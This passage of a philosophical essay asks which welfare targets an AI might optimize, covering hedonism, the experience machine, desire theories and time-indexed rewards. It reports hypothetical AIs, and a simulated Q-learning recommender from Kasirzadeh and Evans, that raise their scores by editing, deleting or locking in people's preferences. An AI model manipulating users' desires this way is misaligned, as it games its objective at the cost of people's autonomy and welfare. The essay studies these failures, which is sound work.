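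An AI could fake other signs of pleasure besides smiles. Researchers often ask people to rate their experiences, for example from −4 for the most unpleasant to +4 for the most pleasant. People use such scales differently, so an AI could raise someone's ratings by teaching her to call an ordinary afternoon a +4. Berridge's work points to a subtler problem with measuring pleasure by how eagerly people seek an experience, or by their dopamine. An AI that used either measure would have given B-19 an excellent score, and it could fill the world with people who constantly press buttons but enjoy very little.

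Hedonists can object to all of these fakes. Philosophers have mostly used a thought experiment to discuss whether hedonists can also object to real bliss.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick describes an experience machine. Neuropsychologists would stimulate the user's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her head. She would choose her experiences in advance and, once inside, would think they were really happening. Nozick adds that other people can plug in too, so she need not stay out to look after them. He thinks people would refuse because they want to do certain things and be a certain sort of person, not just have the experience of doing so.

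Later philosophers turned his case into an argument about welfare:

1. If welfare consists only in pleasure, then the life with more pleasure is always the better life for the person living it.
2. A life in the machine would contain more pleasure than a real life.
3. A life in the machine would not be better for the person living it.
4. So welfare does not consist only in pleasure.

A hedonist has to accept the first premise, and the second is true by stipulation. The dispute is over the third, which rests on people's reluctance to plug in.

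That reluctance may have little to do with their welfare. Someone might refuse because she has promised to visit her mother, or because she can't help imagining that the machine will break down. Dan Weijers (2014) gave people a version of Nozick's scenario and found that 84% preferred reality, but some of their reasons were about things the scenario had ruled out.

People may also prefer the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that they had lived their lives so far inside an experience machine, and asked whether they would stay connected or return to reality. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay, compared with 50% of those told they were really rich artists in Monaco and 87% of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison. If contact with reality mattered more than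 anything else, nearly everyone should have left. Status quo bias, the tendency to favour whatever one already has, explains part of people's usual refusal to enter the machine, but it can't explain why 54% of those told nothing about their real lives gave up a familiar life for an unknown one.

Some hedonists distrust the intuition itself. Matthew Silverstein (2000) argues that people come to want real achievements and real friends because pursuing them has usually led to happiness, and that this desire persists even in an imaginary case where it no longer does so. If so, people could strongly wish to stay out of the machine even if it would be good for them. But similar explanations are available for almost any intuition, so this reply may also undermine the intuition that pleasure is good.

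How the pleasure is delivered also matters. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that people were more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to plug into a machine that did so. An AI trying to raise someone's mood could offer her something much more like the pill than the machine.

The studies weaken the argument against hedonism but don't refute it, since many people still choose reality when the usual bias favors the machine. Nozick's machine supplies a whole imaginary life, with novels and friends. An AI that counts only pleasure has no reason to provide all that if one repeated experience is just as pleasant.

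### Better pleasures

Hedonists can try to exclude these outcomes by giving some pleasures more weight than others. John Stuart Mill held that the pleasures of the intellect are of higher quality than those of the body, and that the higher of two pleasures is the one that people who have experienced both prefer. A Millian AI would not aim for bliss without content. But it could alter a person so that any poem, however bad, thrilled her, or repeatedly stimulate her brain to give her the experience of understanding a great proof. If it judged quality by asking experienced people which pleasures they preferred, it could also alter their preferences.

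Feldman discusses forms of hedonism that adjust the value of a pleasure to fit its object. In one version, a pleasure counts for more if the person is pleased about something true. In another, it counts for more if its object deserves to be enjoyed. Either can be written as

$$V = \sum_i w_i \, I_i \, D_i$$

where $I_i$ is the intensity of a pleasure, $D_i$ is how long it lasts, and $w_i$ is the adjustment. Suppose that $w_i$ is 1 for a pleasure that meets the condition and 0.1 for one that fails it. The table applies this to four ways for Ana to spend a day, with invented intensities.

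| What Ana enjoys | Intensity × hours | Adjusted for truth | Adjusted for truth and desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing the violin, unaltered | 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Being a famous soloist, which she falsely believes she is | 9 × 12 = 108 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Lying on the floor, after an alteration | 9 × 12 = 108 | 108 | 10.8 |
| Hearing a great recording, after an alteration | 9 × 12 = 108 | 108 | 108 |

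The adjustment for truth addresses the experience machine, which depends on false beliefs. It does not address Muehlhauser and Helm's example of people who are delighted to be lying on the ground, because they really are lying there. An AI with this target would make people delight in trivial facts instead of deceiving them.

If the value of a pleasure depends on whether its object deserves to be enjoyed, the AI can't meet its target by giving Ana twelve hours of ecstasy from lying on the floor, which hardly deserves it. But many things do deserve to be enjoyed, and the AI can increase Ana's pleasure in them without helping her do anything. A defender could cap the value of each pleasure at what its object deserves, so that even a great recording would add only a limited amount. The AI would then need to vary what Ana enjoys. She could spend her days enraptured by music, sunsets and strangers'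 good news, and never practise or speak to her brother. That may not be a bad life, but she would enjoy it because the AI had changed her.

To adjust pleasure for desert, programmers would also have to specify which things are worth enjoying, and how much. That would be something close to a list of objective goods, with pleasure as the way of benefiting from them. They could instead discount pleasures that come from tampering, much as Sumner, in a different theory, requires happiness to be authentic. That would block the alterations in the table, but only by making a pleasure's value depend on how it came about, which Bentham's hedonism never does.

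### The committed hedonist's reply

A committed hedonist can reject all of these repairs. On this view, if the AI gives Ana lasting and intense pleasure, she is better off, even if outsiders find her life empty. She no longer plays the violin, but the violin was only worth what she felt while playing or hearing it. *The Hedonistic Imperative* treats value as a kind of experience that biology can maximize, which would make an altered brain as good a source of value as an orchestra. According to *Book Review*, a discussion of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom urges readers not to reflexively dismiss safe electrically induced bliss.

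The hedonist can find some support in medicine. Hardly anyone thinks that Mayberg's patients were worse off because an electrical current, rather than good news, lifted their depression. If it is good to raise someone's mood from terrible to normal this way, the hedonist can ask why raising it further would not be. One answer is that the treatment restored the patients' ability to respond to events, whereas permanent bliss would take that ability away from a healthy person. Pearce's gradients are meant to meet this objection, since people whose moods still rose and fell would have a reason to avoid danger and seek out friends.

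Ana's refusal is harder to answer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) offers the reply that a person's brain contains many systems that favour different actions, and the ones that control what she says may refuse an experience that most of the others would welcome. A hedonist can therefore claim to side with the majority of these systems. The essay also gives two reasons for doubting that anyone should act on this claim. An outsider's estimate of what her brain would welcome could easily be less accurate than her own, and the power to overrule people this way invites abuse.

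Berridge's findings make that doubt more serious. An AI that tried to increase Ana's liking but increased her wanting instead would leave her asking for more stimulation and protesting whenever it stopped, as B-19 did. Her pleas would look like proof that the hedonist was right, even if she felt almost no pleasure.

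## Preference targets and the editing of desires

A desire is satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be. An AI can bring that about by changing the world or by changing the desire. Preference editing means changing what a person wants so that it is easier to satisfy. The AI might add new desires that are already satisfied, replace hard desires with easy ones, or remove frustrated desires. How much each edit raises the AI's score depends on how the target counts satisfied and frustrated desires.

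Suppose Ana has three desires, with invented strengths. She wants to reconcile with her brother (10) and to play the violin well (8), and neither desire is satisfied. She also wants to keep taking her evening walk (4), which she does. The AI can help her satisfy the first two desires, or it can edit her desires. One edit gives her an intense desire (40) for the moon to keep circling the Earth.

| What the AI does | Satisfied | Frustrated | Satisfied minus frustrated | Share satisfied |
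|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 18 | −14 | 18% |
| Helps with both | 22 | 0 | 22 | 100% |
| Adds the desire about the moon | 44 | 18 | 26 | 71% |
| Replaces both with equally strong, easy desires | 22 | 0 | 22 | 100% |
| Removes both | 4 | 0 | 4 | 100% |

A target that adds up satisfaction and subtracts frustration favours adding the desire about the moon, even though Ana still can't play and her brother still isn't speaking to her. If 40 were not enough, the AI could add another such desire. Adding the moon desire doesn't help under a target that only minimizes frustration, but that target treats removing Ana's two frustrated desires as being as good as fulfilling them. A target that maximizes the share of her desires that are satisfied also treats the two as equal. Replacing her desires scores the same as helping her in every column, so under any of these targets the AI will choose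 whichever of the two takes less effort.

Ana may also have a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change. If she wants nobody to tamper with her love of the violin, an edit to it frustrates that desire and loses the AI some points. But gains elsewhere can outweigh a meta-preference, as they can any other desire, or the AI can edit the meta-preference too.

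### An addiction with a lifetime supply

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) calls a desire-fulfilment theory summative if it adds up all the desires a person fulfils. He argues against this kind of theory with a thought experiment, which St. Jules reproduces in full in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*. Parfit offers to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning from then on, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't fulfil it within an hour. Parfit will supply all the drug you need, so you will always fulfil it in time. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and your life will otherwise go on as it does now.

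Most people would refuse, and Parfit supposes that they would go on regretting the addiction if he injected them anyway. But their objection might be fairly mild, since they would lose only their freedom from addiction and the small convenience of not carrying a syringe. The morning desires are much stronger and recur every day for life. A summative theory therefore implies that Parfit benefits them by making them addicts.

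A preference target by itself gives an AI a reason to offer you the drug, but a pleasure target would not, because the drug makes no difference to how pleasant your life is.

Some defenders of desire theories reply that the drug produces the wrong kind of desire. Chris Heathwood (2019) distinguishes merely being disposed to do something from finding it genuinely attractive, and he holds that only the second kind of desire matters to welfare. The distinction resembles Berridge's between wanting and liking. On this view, an addict who feels driven to inject but has no enthusiasm for it gains nothing when he does, so Parfit's offer would not benefit him. But an AI that could make people enthusiastic could still meet a desire-based objective by editing their desires. It could, for example, make Ana sincerely thrilled every night that the moon was still there.

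Parfit's remedy is to count only global preferences, which are about a part of one's life considered as a whole, or about the whole of it. Someone who compares a life with the addiction to a life without it will prefer the life without it, and the thousands of morning desires no longer count. This is an improvement, because an AI can no longer raise its score by satisfying many small desires. But an AI that could make Ana want the drug each morning could presumably also make her want to have lived an addict's life, and her global preference would then favour what the AI had done to her.

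### Getting rid of frustrated desires

Christoph Fehige rejects the idea that satisfied desires add value. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), he imagines painting the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and giving Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. He doubts that this does Kate a favour. He explains why with a view he calls antifrustrationism, on which a satisfied preference is no better than having no preference, while a frustrated one is worse. Peter Singer compares this to a ledger in which a new desire is a debt and satisfying it only cancels the debt.

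Antifrustrationism explains what is wrong with Parfit's offer, since the drug creates a desire each morning only to satisfy it. It also allows that, once Kate has swallowed the pill, she is better off if the tree is red. But it implies a bleak view of life. If satisfaction never counts in anyone's favour, then a person who got everything she ever wanted did no better than if she had never been born, and one disappointment would make her life worse than never being born. Fehige accepts these implications, but few others have.

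If an AI's target is antifrustrationism, the danger is that it will remove desires rather than add them. Once Ana no longer cares about her brother, her quarrel with him stops counting against the AI. A thorough optimizer would also remove desires that are satisfied now but might be frustrated later, such as her desire for evening walks, which a leg injury could prevent. The target would be most securely met by a person who wanted nothing, not even to stay alive. An antifrustrationist could object that Ana's earlier desires remain frustrated after she loses them and should still count. That would penalize the edit, but it requires the AI to keep counting desires that nobody has any more.

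Wanting less isn't always a loss. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus advised his students to wish for things to happen as they do happen, and Buddhists have practised giving up craving for about 2,500 years. People who follow this advice usually choose to, and work at it for years, because they think their desires were making them miserable. An AI that deleted Ana's desires overnight would produce a similar preference-satisfaction score without her choosing the change or seeing a reason for it.

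### Sour grapes

People also lose desires without anyone removing them. An adaptive preference is one that has shifted to fit the options a person has. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society when a lack of options may already have shaped those wants. He distinguished the fox's change of mind, which the fox doesn't notice, from character planning, in which someone tries to change their own desires.

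Deprivation can change what people want, which Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum made a central objection to measuring welfare by satisfied desires. Sen observed that people in lasting deprivation, such as landless labourers, often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. He cited a 1944 health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows were generally the more deprived group.

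In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it as unjust. The programme gave them new desires that they couldn't yet satisfy. This moved them towards the first row of Ana's table, with more frustration and a lower share of desires satisfied. An AI with a preference target would have had a reason to cancel the programme, unless it predicted that the women's protests would soon bring them water.

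An AI can therefore change people's preferences without altering their brains directly. It can leave their circumstances as they are and wait for them to stop minding, or it can deliberately restrict their options, as the robot does in the cooking game.

The obvious fix is to exclude adaptive preferences, and any others that arose in the wrong way, but satisfying such preferences still seems to benefit people. If someone hypnotizes Ana into wanting a particular book, she still seems better off having it. Elizabeth Barnes (2009) argues that people too readily use the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss what disabled people say about their own lives. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to love wheelchair basketball has adapted to her options, but it would be strange to deny that basketball benefits her. The exclusion also lets an AI add any number of desires by approved methods.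 For example, it could interest Ana in forty new hobbies by giving her a pleasant introductory talk on each.

### The pill and the bare person

Replacement is the hardest edit to object to on a desire theory, because it can leave someone with a full set of strong, satisfied desires. Richard Arneson (2006) imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to particular friends and family, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will instantly remove these desires and make him want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He is assured that taking it will make him more satisfied over his lifetime.

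St. Jules replaces the television and sermons with reading science, a more respectable obsession, so that snobbery doesn't affect the verdict. In this version, the pill will make Arneson leave his family and spend most of his time happily reading. He was already doing very well without the pill, but he'll do even better with it on every measure of satisfaction, happiness and fulfilment. Nobody deceives him, so the usual objections to the experience machine don't apply. If greater satisfaction over a lifetime is always better for someone, the pill is better for Arneson, however much he dreads losing Sam.

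John Rawls objected to this way of thinking in 1982. He argued that people who accepted it would be "bare persons", ready to give up any conviction, attachment or loyalty whenever they expected more satisfaction overall from a different set. Ana, for example, would stop caring about her brother if someone offered her a sibling who was easier to get on with.

A utilitarian can accept that the pill would benefit Arneson and still refuse to force it on him. Nobody could be sure that it would work, and a society that overrode people's refusals would destroy the trust that everyone's welfare depends on. St. Jules agrees that these are probably good reasons in practice. He denies that they are the fundamental objection, because he thinks the pill would be worse for Arneson even if it worked perfectly and nobody else found out. A rule against forcing people is puzzling if it only keeps them from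 what would be best for them.

Another reply is that once Arneson has taken the pill, he will be glad he did and won't want to go back. But if someone then slipped him a second pill that restored his old desires, and he returned to Sam and his bicycle, he could judge with full knowledge of both lives that the first pill had been a mistake. He approves of whichever desires he has at the time, so his approval afterwards can't settle whether the first pill was a mistake.

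Arneson suggests that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. Perhaps there is no common scale for comparing the two sets of desires. This would remove an AI's reason to hand out the pill, but St. Jules points out that it would also remove any reason based on the friend's welfare to stop the pill from being handed out.

Dale Dorsey (2019) describes Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and would pass the last remaining tests. She could instead take a pill that makes her prefer to remain a pilot. *Change Your Desires to Fit the World or Change the World* notes that, if everything else is equal, her welfare score will be the same either way, since she'll spend a long future doing what she wants. If her reasons depend only on that score, she has as much reason to take the pill as to sit the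 tests. This is the tie between help and replacement in Ana's table.

Dorsey thinks that Faith owes it to herself to become an astronaut. He accepts the welfare score but denies that it determines what someone has reason to do for her own sake. Faith's reasons come from what she wants independently of the choice she is making, and she wants to go into space. So when the pill would produce the higher score, Dorsey's view allows her to have a self-interested reason to choose the option that leaves her worse off, which is hard to explain. People who think the pill would be a tragedy for Faith probably think so because they believe it would make her worse off. If they are right, the theory that produces the score is wrong, and no longer acting on the score doesn't fix the theory.

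### Satisfying the desires that people already have

Brian Barry answered Rawls in 1989 by separating two ideas that desire theorists tend to fail to distinguish. The first is that it's good for people to have satisfied desires, and so good to give them more. The second is that it's good for people to get what they want. Barry adapted a slogan from population ethics, in which some philosophers favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Desire theorists can likewise favour satisfying the desires people have but be neutral about giving them new desires that will be satisfied. On the first idea, Arneson should take the pill. On the second, he loses Sam by taking it, and the pleasures of his new life don't make up for that, because he never wanted them.

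St. Jules calls theories of the second kind preference-affecting views, and traces them to Barry and to work by Krister Bykvist in 1996. These views appeal to many people who already like desire theories. The world is supposed to fit a desire, so changing the desire instead looks like cheating. Connie Rosati (1996) similarly argues that hypnosis and brain surgery may get a person to care about all sorts of things, but that those things don't suit her, because someone has changed her to fit them.

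The slogan is hard to turn into a rule that an AI could follow. The simplest rule counts only the desires someone has now. It rules out the pill, since Arneson doesn't now want to spend his life reading science. But it also leaves out desires he is certain to have later. If he doesn't now care about his old age, the rule gives an AI no reason to help him save for it.

A rule that counts the desires a person actually has, at any time, includes those again. But which desires Ana actually has depends on what the AI does. If the AI makes her want to listen to the radio, the rule counts that desire, and the AI gets credit for satisfying it.

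A better rule counts only the desires that will exist whatever the AI chooses. It counts Arneson's desire for a comfortable old age, which he will have with or without the pill, but not his desire to read science all day, which he will have only if he takes it. For the same reason, it excludes the desire that Parfit's drug creates and Ana's desire about the moon. It also handles replacement, because Ana cares about the violin and her brother, but not the radio, before the AI decides anything.

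This rule gives different results depending on which system is choosing. Suppose a company runs two systems, and the first makes Ana want an expensive watch. The second can't affect whether she wants it, so it takes the desire as given and scores well by getting her the watch. Taken alone, that seems right, since she'd be unhappy without it. But each system can treat what the other does to her as a fixed fact about her. The score also changes over time for a single system. Once the first system has edited Ana, her new desires no longer depend on its next decision, so it then has a reason to protect them.

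Children are a harder test for a rule that counts only the desires a person would have under any upbringing. A newborn has no opinions about music, religion or careers, and almost everything she comes to want will depend on how others bring her up. The rule can count her future wish to be free of pain, and probably her wish for company. It can't weigh the pleasure she would take in mathematics against the boredom of a childhood without it, because she'll want to do mathematics only if somebody introduces her to it. The rule would therefore give an AI tutor very little guidance. It also has trouble explaining why it is bad for a baby to die, since she doesn't yet have most of the desires she would have lived for. Theories that count every satisfied desire explain this easily.

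Preference-affecting views do better with changes that people choose for themselves. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* describes Hansel, who is easily distracted at work and wants to want to work. Wanting this isn't enough to motivate him, so he successfully puts himself through conditioning, which satisfies a meta-preference he already had. St. Jules, replying to a reader, makes the same point about people who change their tastes by practice, since they usually have a preference for doing so.

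Other welcome changes don't satisfy any earlier desire. Someone whose friend persuades her to try a new dish may love it for the rest of her life, and it seems perverse to deny that the friend benefited her. A defender can say that the dish satisfied her existing desire to enjoy her food. But if such general desires count, an AI can appeal to them too, since Arneson presumably wanted to be happy and the pill is one way to make him happy.

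The same problem affects Diana, whose AI trainer nudges her off the couch. She is glad about the exercise only if the AI nudges her, so the rule ignores her gladness, just as it ignores Bob's later enthusiasm for conspiracy theories. The rule protects Bob, but it also gives no reason to nudge Diana unless she already has another desire, perhaps to be fit, that the exercise would serve. Idealized preferences, those she would have if she were better informed, might distinguish the two cases, but using them requires deciding whether to inform Diana as she is before the nudge or as she is after it.

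One compromise is to give newly created satisfaction some weight, but require an unusually large gain before it can override people's existing desires. St. Jules rejects this as still imposing too much on them. It would also be a weak safeguard against an optimizer. A small improvement wouldn't justify giving Arneson the pill, but an AI that kept adding strong desires could eventually exceed any fixed threshold.

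### A recommender that learned to change tastes

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses a small simulation to test whether a learning algorithm would find preference editing by itself, which none of the cases above tests. A recommender shows a simulated user 30 political articles, one after another, and chooses each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Each user has a probability of clicking on each kind of article. The "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the others. The other users are a moderate left user, a centrist, and two right-wing users who mirror the left-wing ones.

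The researchers gave these users one psychological trait: seeing a right-wing article makes a left-wing user more likely to click on left-wing articles afterwards, up to a maximum probability of 0.75, and right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the corresponding way. They based this loosely on evidence that people sometimes become more polarized when they see a lot of content from the other side. The recommender can't observe these probabilities. It records only what it has shown and what the user has clicked.

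Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates from trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring. They then ran it 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the articles to find out what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it switched to left-wing ones. It did the opposite with right-wing users. It couldn't usefully shift the centrist's tastes, so it recommended articles according to his initial preferences. The same three stages appeared with users it hadn't been trained on.

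For the strong left user, this can increase total clicks. Showing him eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses about 2.4 expected clicks. If his probability of clicking then rises from 0.4 to the maximum, the last 15 articles bring in up to 5.25 more clicks. The recommender trades a temporary loss for a lasting gain, as in Bob's case. In terms of Ana's table, it strengthens a desire because that desire is easy to satisfy, which raises the score under a target that adds up satisfaction.

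Kasirzadeh and Evans identify this behaviour by asking whether the recommender acts differently than it would if it had learned in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's tastes. Unlike the no-action baseline, this comparison doesn't require defining what inaction would mean for a news feed.

The simulation shows that an ordinary algorithm can learn how to change people's tastes without anyone programming in the fact that tastes can change. The researchers built that opportunity into the simulation, so the result doesn't show that it exists in real life. The simulated users respond only to the recommender, and commercial systems use more complex algorithms that may not find the best strategy. A crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the articles, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this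 worrying because training still led repeatedly to the manipulative policy. The similar reward also suggests that, at least in this simulation, a developer could have ruled out the manipulation and lost very few clicks.

Experiments on real users have begun to test whether feeds change people. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of about 1,250 users of the social network X for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Showing people more or less content that expressed hostility towards political opponents changed their feelings about the other party by around two points on a 100-point scale. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed engaged more and moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, but switching away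 from it produced no comparable shift in the opposite direction.

Both experiments measured political attitudes, which are only a small part of what people want. Neither tested whether the platform's algorithm had learned to change users because changed users click more. The attitudes could instead have shifted as a side effect of showing people whatever held their attention, and a company that wanted to prevent the shift would need to know which had happened.

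## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

Making a person easier to please raises an AI's score only if the AI's target counts her new preferences. A developer might therefore try to keep the AI from changing her preferences by choosing which of her verdicts the target uses. It could use her verdict at each moment, at the end, at the start, or the one she would give under better conditions than she will ever be in.

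Carroll and colleagues compare these choices in their model. Each target in the table adds up the scores from every step, and the targets differ only in which state of mind the scores come from. The totals cover ten steps for Bob, who starts with no interest in conspiracy theories. As before, natural Bob gives conspiracy content −100 and inaction 10, while influenced Bob gives conspiracy content 100 and inaction −100.

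| Target | Preferences that score each step | AI always shows conspiracy content | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those Bob has at that step | 800 | 100 |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with | 1,000 | 100 |
| Initial reward | Those he starts with | −1,000 | 100 |
| Privileged reward | One set the designer considers correct (here, natural Bob's) | −1,000 | 100 |

Real-time reward is appealing because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. But it leads the AI to convert Bob, because his natural self judges only one step out of ten.

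Final reward judges everything that happened by the preferences a person has at the end, which allows for hindsight. A student who hated learning Latin may be glad of it years later, and people often understand an experience better once it is over. But an AI with this objective can change the preferences used to judge the outcome. Bob's original objection doesn't count, so converting him increases the AI's reward even over a single step. The AI could also neglect Ana for years and then, on the last day, make her content with how things had gone.

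Initial reward removes that opportunity because it scores every step by Bob's initial preferences, even if they later change. Those preferences assign −100 to each step of conspiracy content, so the AI does not influence him.

### Lock-in

Suppose instead that Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI meets him. By his initial preferences, ten steps of conspiracy content are worth 1,000 and ten steps of inaction are worth −1,000, so the AI keeps him a believer. If he lost interest, the AI would convert him back, even though he would by then want it to stop. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, a term others have used for the danger that advanced AI could fix a whole society's values in place. Periodically updating the preferences the AI tries to satisfy might not change Bob's situation, because whenever the developers asked him, he would say he wanted to stay as he was.

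Lock-in can also occur in the cooking game, where real-time reward led the robot to push a player towards carrying onions. Under initial reward, the robot has the opposite incentive. The player passes the onions and notices that dropping one in a pot would help the team's score. If she did, she would start to enjoy it and want to spend less time on soups, so the robot stops her from picking up the onion.

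Sometimes people want to be held to their earlier preferences, as Alice did when she told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) describes someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media but knows that once he logs on he'll want to stay for thirty. He can install an app that logs him off. But if people always had to stick to the plan that once seemed best, they could never act on new preferences, and Pettigrew sees no reason to give the past that much control.

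The app seems reasonable because the change it guards against lasts only while he is logged on, and he rejects it before and afterwards. A man who loses interest in conspiracy theories for good isn't having a temporary lapse. Some philosophers explain the difference by saying that the urge to stay online doesn't come from a person's true self. That would help a developer only if they could identify the true self without relying on the word of someone the AI may already have changed.

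### Derek the poet

Serving someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike it.

Under initial reward, the best policy is to get Derek writing poetry and keep him writing it, even though each further step is worth −10 by the preferences he then has. The AI would do the same if each step were worth −10,000, because its objective excludes those preferences. The AI changes Derek because the life he originally wanted is one that changes him, and the change doesn't make him easier to please.

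A defender could say that Derek got what he asked for and had accepted the unhappiness in advance. That is a fair defence of encouraging him to start, but a much weaker one of spending years urging him on when he wants to stop.

Real-time reward does better in this case because it counts Derek's unhappiness, so the AI leaves him alone. Under final reward, the AI encourages him until the last step and then stops. He gives up poetry, recovers his old ambition, and looks back with approval on his years as a poet.

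Another of the paper's examples is less realistic but shows even more clearly how an AI can satisfy a preference by replacing it. A man wants to drink two units of water a day, but he drinks only one because he always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, so the outcome gets the best possible score by his initial preferences. It scores −5 by his new preferences, because he is worried and still missing his target.

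A developer could instead pick one set of preferences as correct and use it throughout. Picking natural Bob's preferences protects him whatever state the AI finds him in. But a rule based only on the numbers can't both protect Bob and favor Diana's energized self, because the two cases have identical numbers. Picking a set of preferences also doesn't guarantee that the person will keep them. If the developer privileges Derek's ambition, Derek still ends up an unhappy poet.

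### The ideal adviser

Many philosophers would give priority to the preferences that a person would have if she knew more. In Peter Railton's 1986 example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. If he were fully informed, he would want himself to drink clear fluids.

Railton's test depends on what the informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want. The informed Lonnie is advising someone who lacks his knowledge, so this can differ greatly from what he would want for himself. If a labourer with no schooling were fully informed, he would know advanced mathematics and might long to work on an unsolved problem, but the actual labourer wouldn't necessarily benefit from attempting it.

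A target based on informed preferences would remove one incentive to edit people. An AI would gain nothing by giving Bob false beliefs that make him want conspiracy content if he would stop wanting it once he knew the truth. But many edits don't depend on false beliefs. Ana's desire about the moon may not rest on any mistake, so more information may not weaken it.

Connie Rosati objected to the ideal adviser theory in a 1995 article. According to Norlin's (1995) review, one of her arguments starts from the claim that what is good for someone must connect with what she cares about. Someone who had fully absorbed what it would be like to live every life open to her might be so different that her original self would have no reason to care about her opinion. Beaulieu (1997) adds that, according to Rosati, the theory identifies people with their current motives and so can't properly address the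 question of what kind of person to be. For example, a selfish man may have generosity as his ideal, but full information might only make him more efficiently selfish. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among his motives, so an informed self would take them into account.

David Sobel (1994) questioned whether anyone could have all the relevant information at once. For some members of an Amish community, not knowing what other lives are available is part of what their life is like. An adviser who knows all the alternatives can't also know what it is like to live as they do.

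Even if these advisers could exist, different versions of a person might have advisers who disagree. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers a bachelor who wants to marry but would stop valuing marriage once he was married. If he wants to be married only on condition that he'll still value it, learning this will change his mind. But if he believes that marriage is sacred, the fact that he would lose this belief gives him no reason to abandon it now. Bykvist thinks ideals are typically like this. Someone who wants to be honest, for example, wants to be honest even in a future where she no longer cares about honesty.

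A theorist could guarantee agreement by defining ideal preferences as those of someone who knows what is objectively worth wanting and wants only that. Bykvist replies that this makes the preferences redundant, because the theory has become an account of what is objectively desirable.

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a related standard for AI, called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would aim for what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. He meant it for humanity as a whole, but Carroll and colleagues note that the same reasoning can apply to one person. They also point out that nobody can ever reach this ideal state of mind, so developers can't ask a person in that state what she wants.

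An AI would have to infer a person's "true" preferences from their behaviour, which includes mistakes. If it assumes people are competent, it may conclude that a weak chess player is trying to lose. To correct for this, it needs to know which moves are mistakes, but that depends on what the player wants. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier work showing that there is no general way to learn people's biases from their behaviour, and they doubt that anyone has a practical way to approximate "true" preferences.

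### Steering the adviser

Bykvist points out that what someone would want if fully informed still depends on her character. So if an AI first makes Ana love listening to the radio, her informed self will probably love it too. A developer could stop the AI from changing the standard this way by basing the informed self on Ana as she was before the AI affected her. This would still tie people to their pasts, though less tightly than initial reward does. If Bob had begun as a believer, for example, he might drop his theories once he knew the facts.

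Working out what a person would want if she were informed also gives an AI a chance to steer the result. J. David Velleman (1988) argued that the same facts can be vividly represented in different ways, which may affect a person's desires differently. If the AI informs Ana in a series of conversations, it can choose what to tell her first and what to emphasise. If it only predicts what she would conclude, the risk depends on its objective. It gains nothing from a wrong prediction if it aims at the verdict she would actually reach once informed, but if it aims at a favourable prediction, it gains from any error in its own favour.

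A perfectly accurate adviser could still recommend editing, because Railton's test is about what the actual person should want. Suppose Ana's adviser, an informed version of herself, knew that her brother would never forgive her and concluded that she'd be better off not caring. An AI could then delete her desire for his forgiveness on the adviser's authority. The AI would have much less freedom than under an ordinary preference target, since the adviser has to favour the particular change. The adviser might also want Ana to give up hope gradually and in her own way. But unless the target counts that wish and gives it enough weight, the AI will use whichever method takes the least effort.

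### Choices that decide who will judge them

People sometimes face similar problems without AI. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses choices, such as having a child, that change what a person values and lead to experiences she can't fully imagine in advance. Pettigrew describes someone who spends his free time with close friends and at an evening club for cognitively disabled adults. He prefers this life to being a parent, but knows that he would prefer being a parent if he adopted a child.

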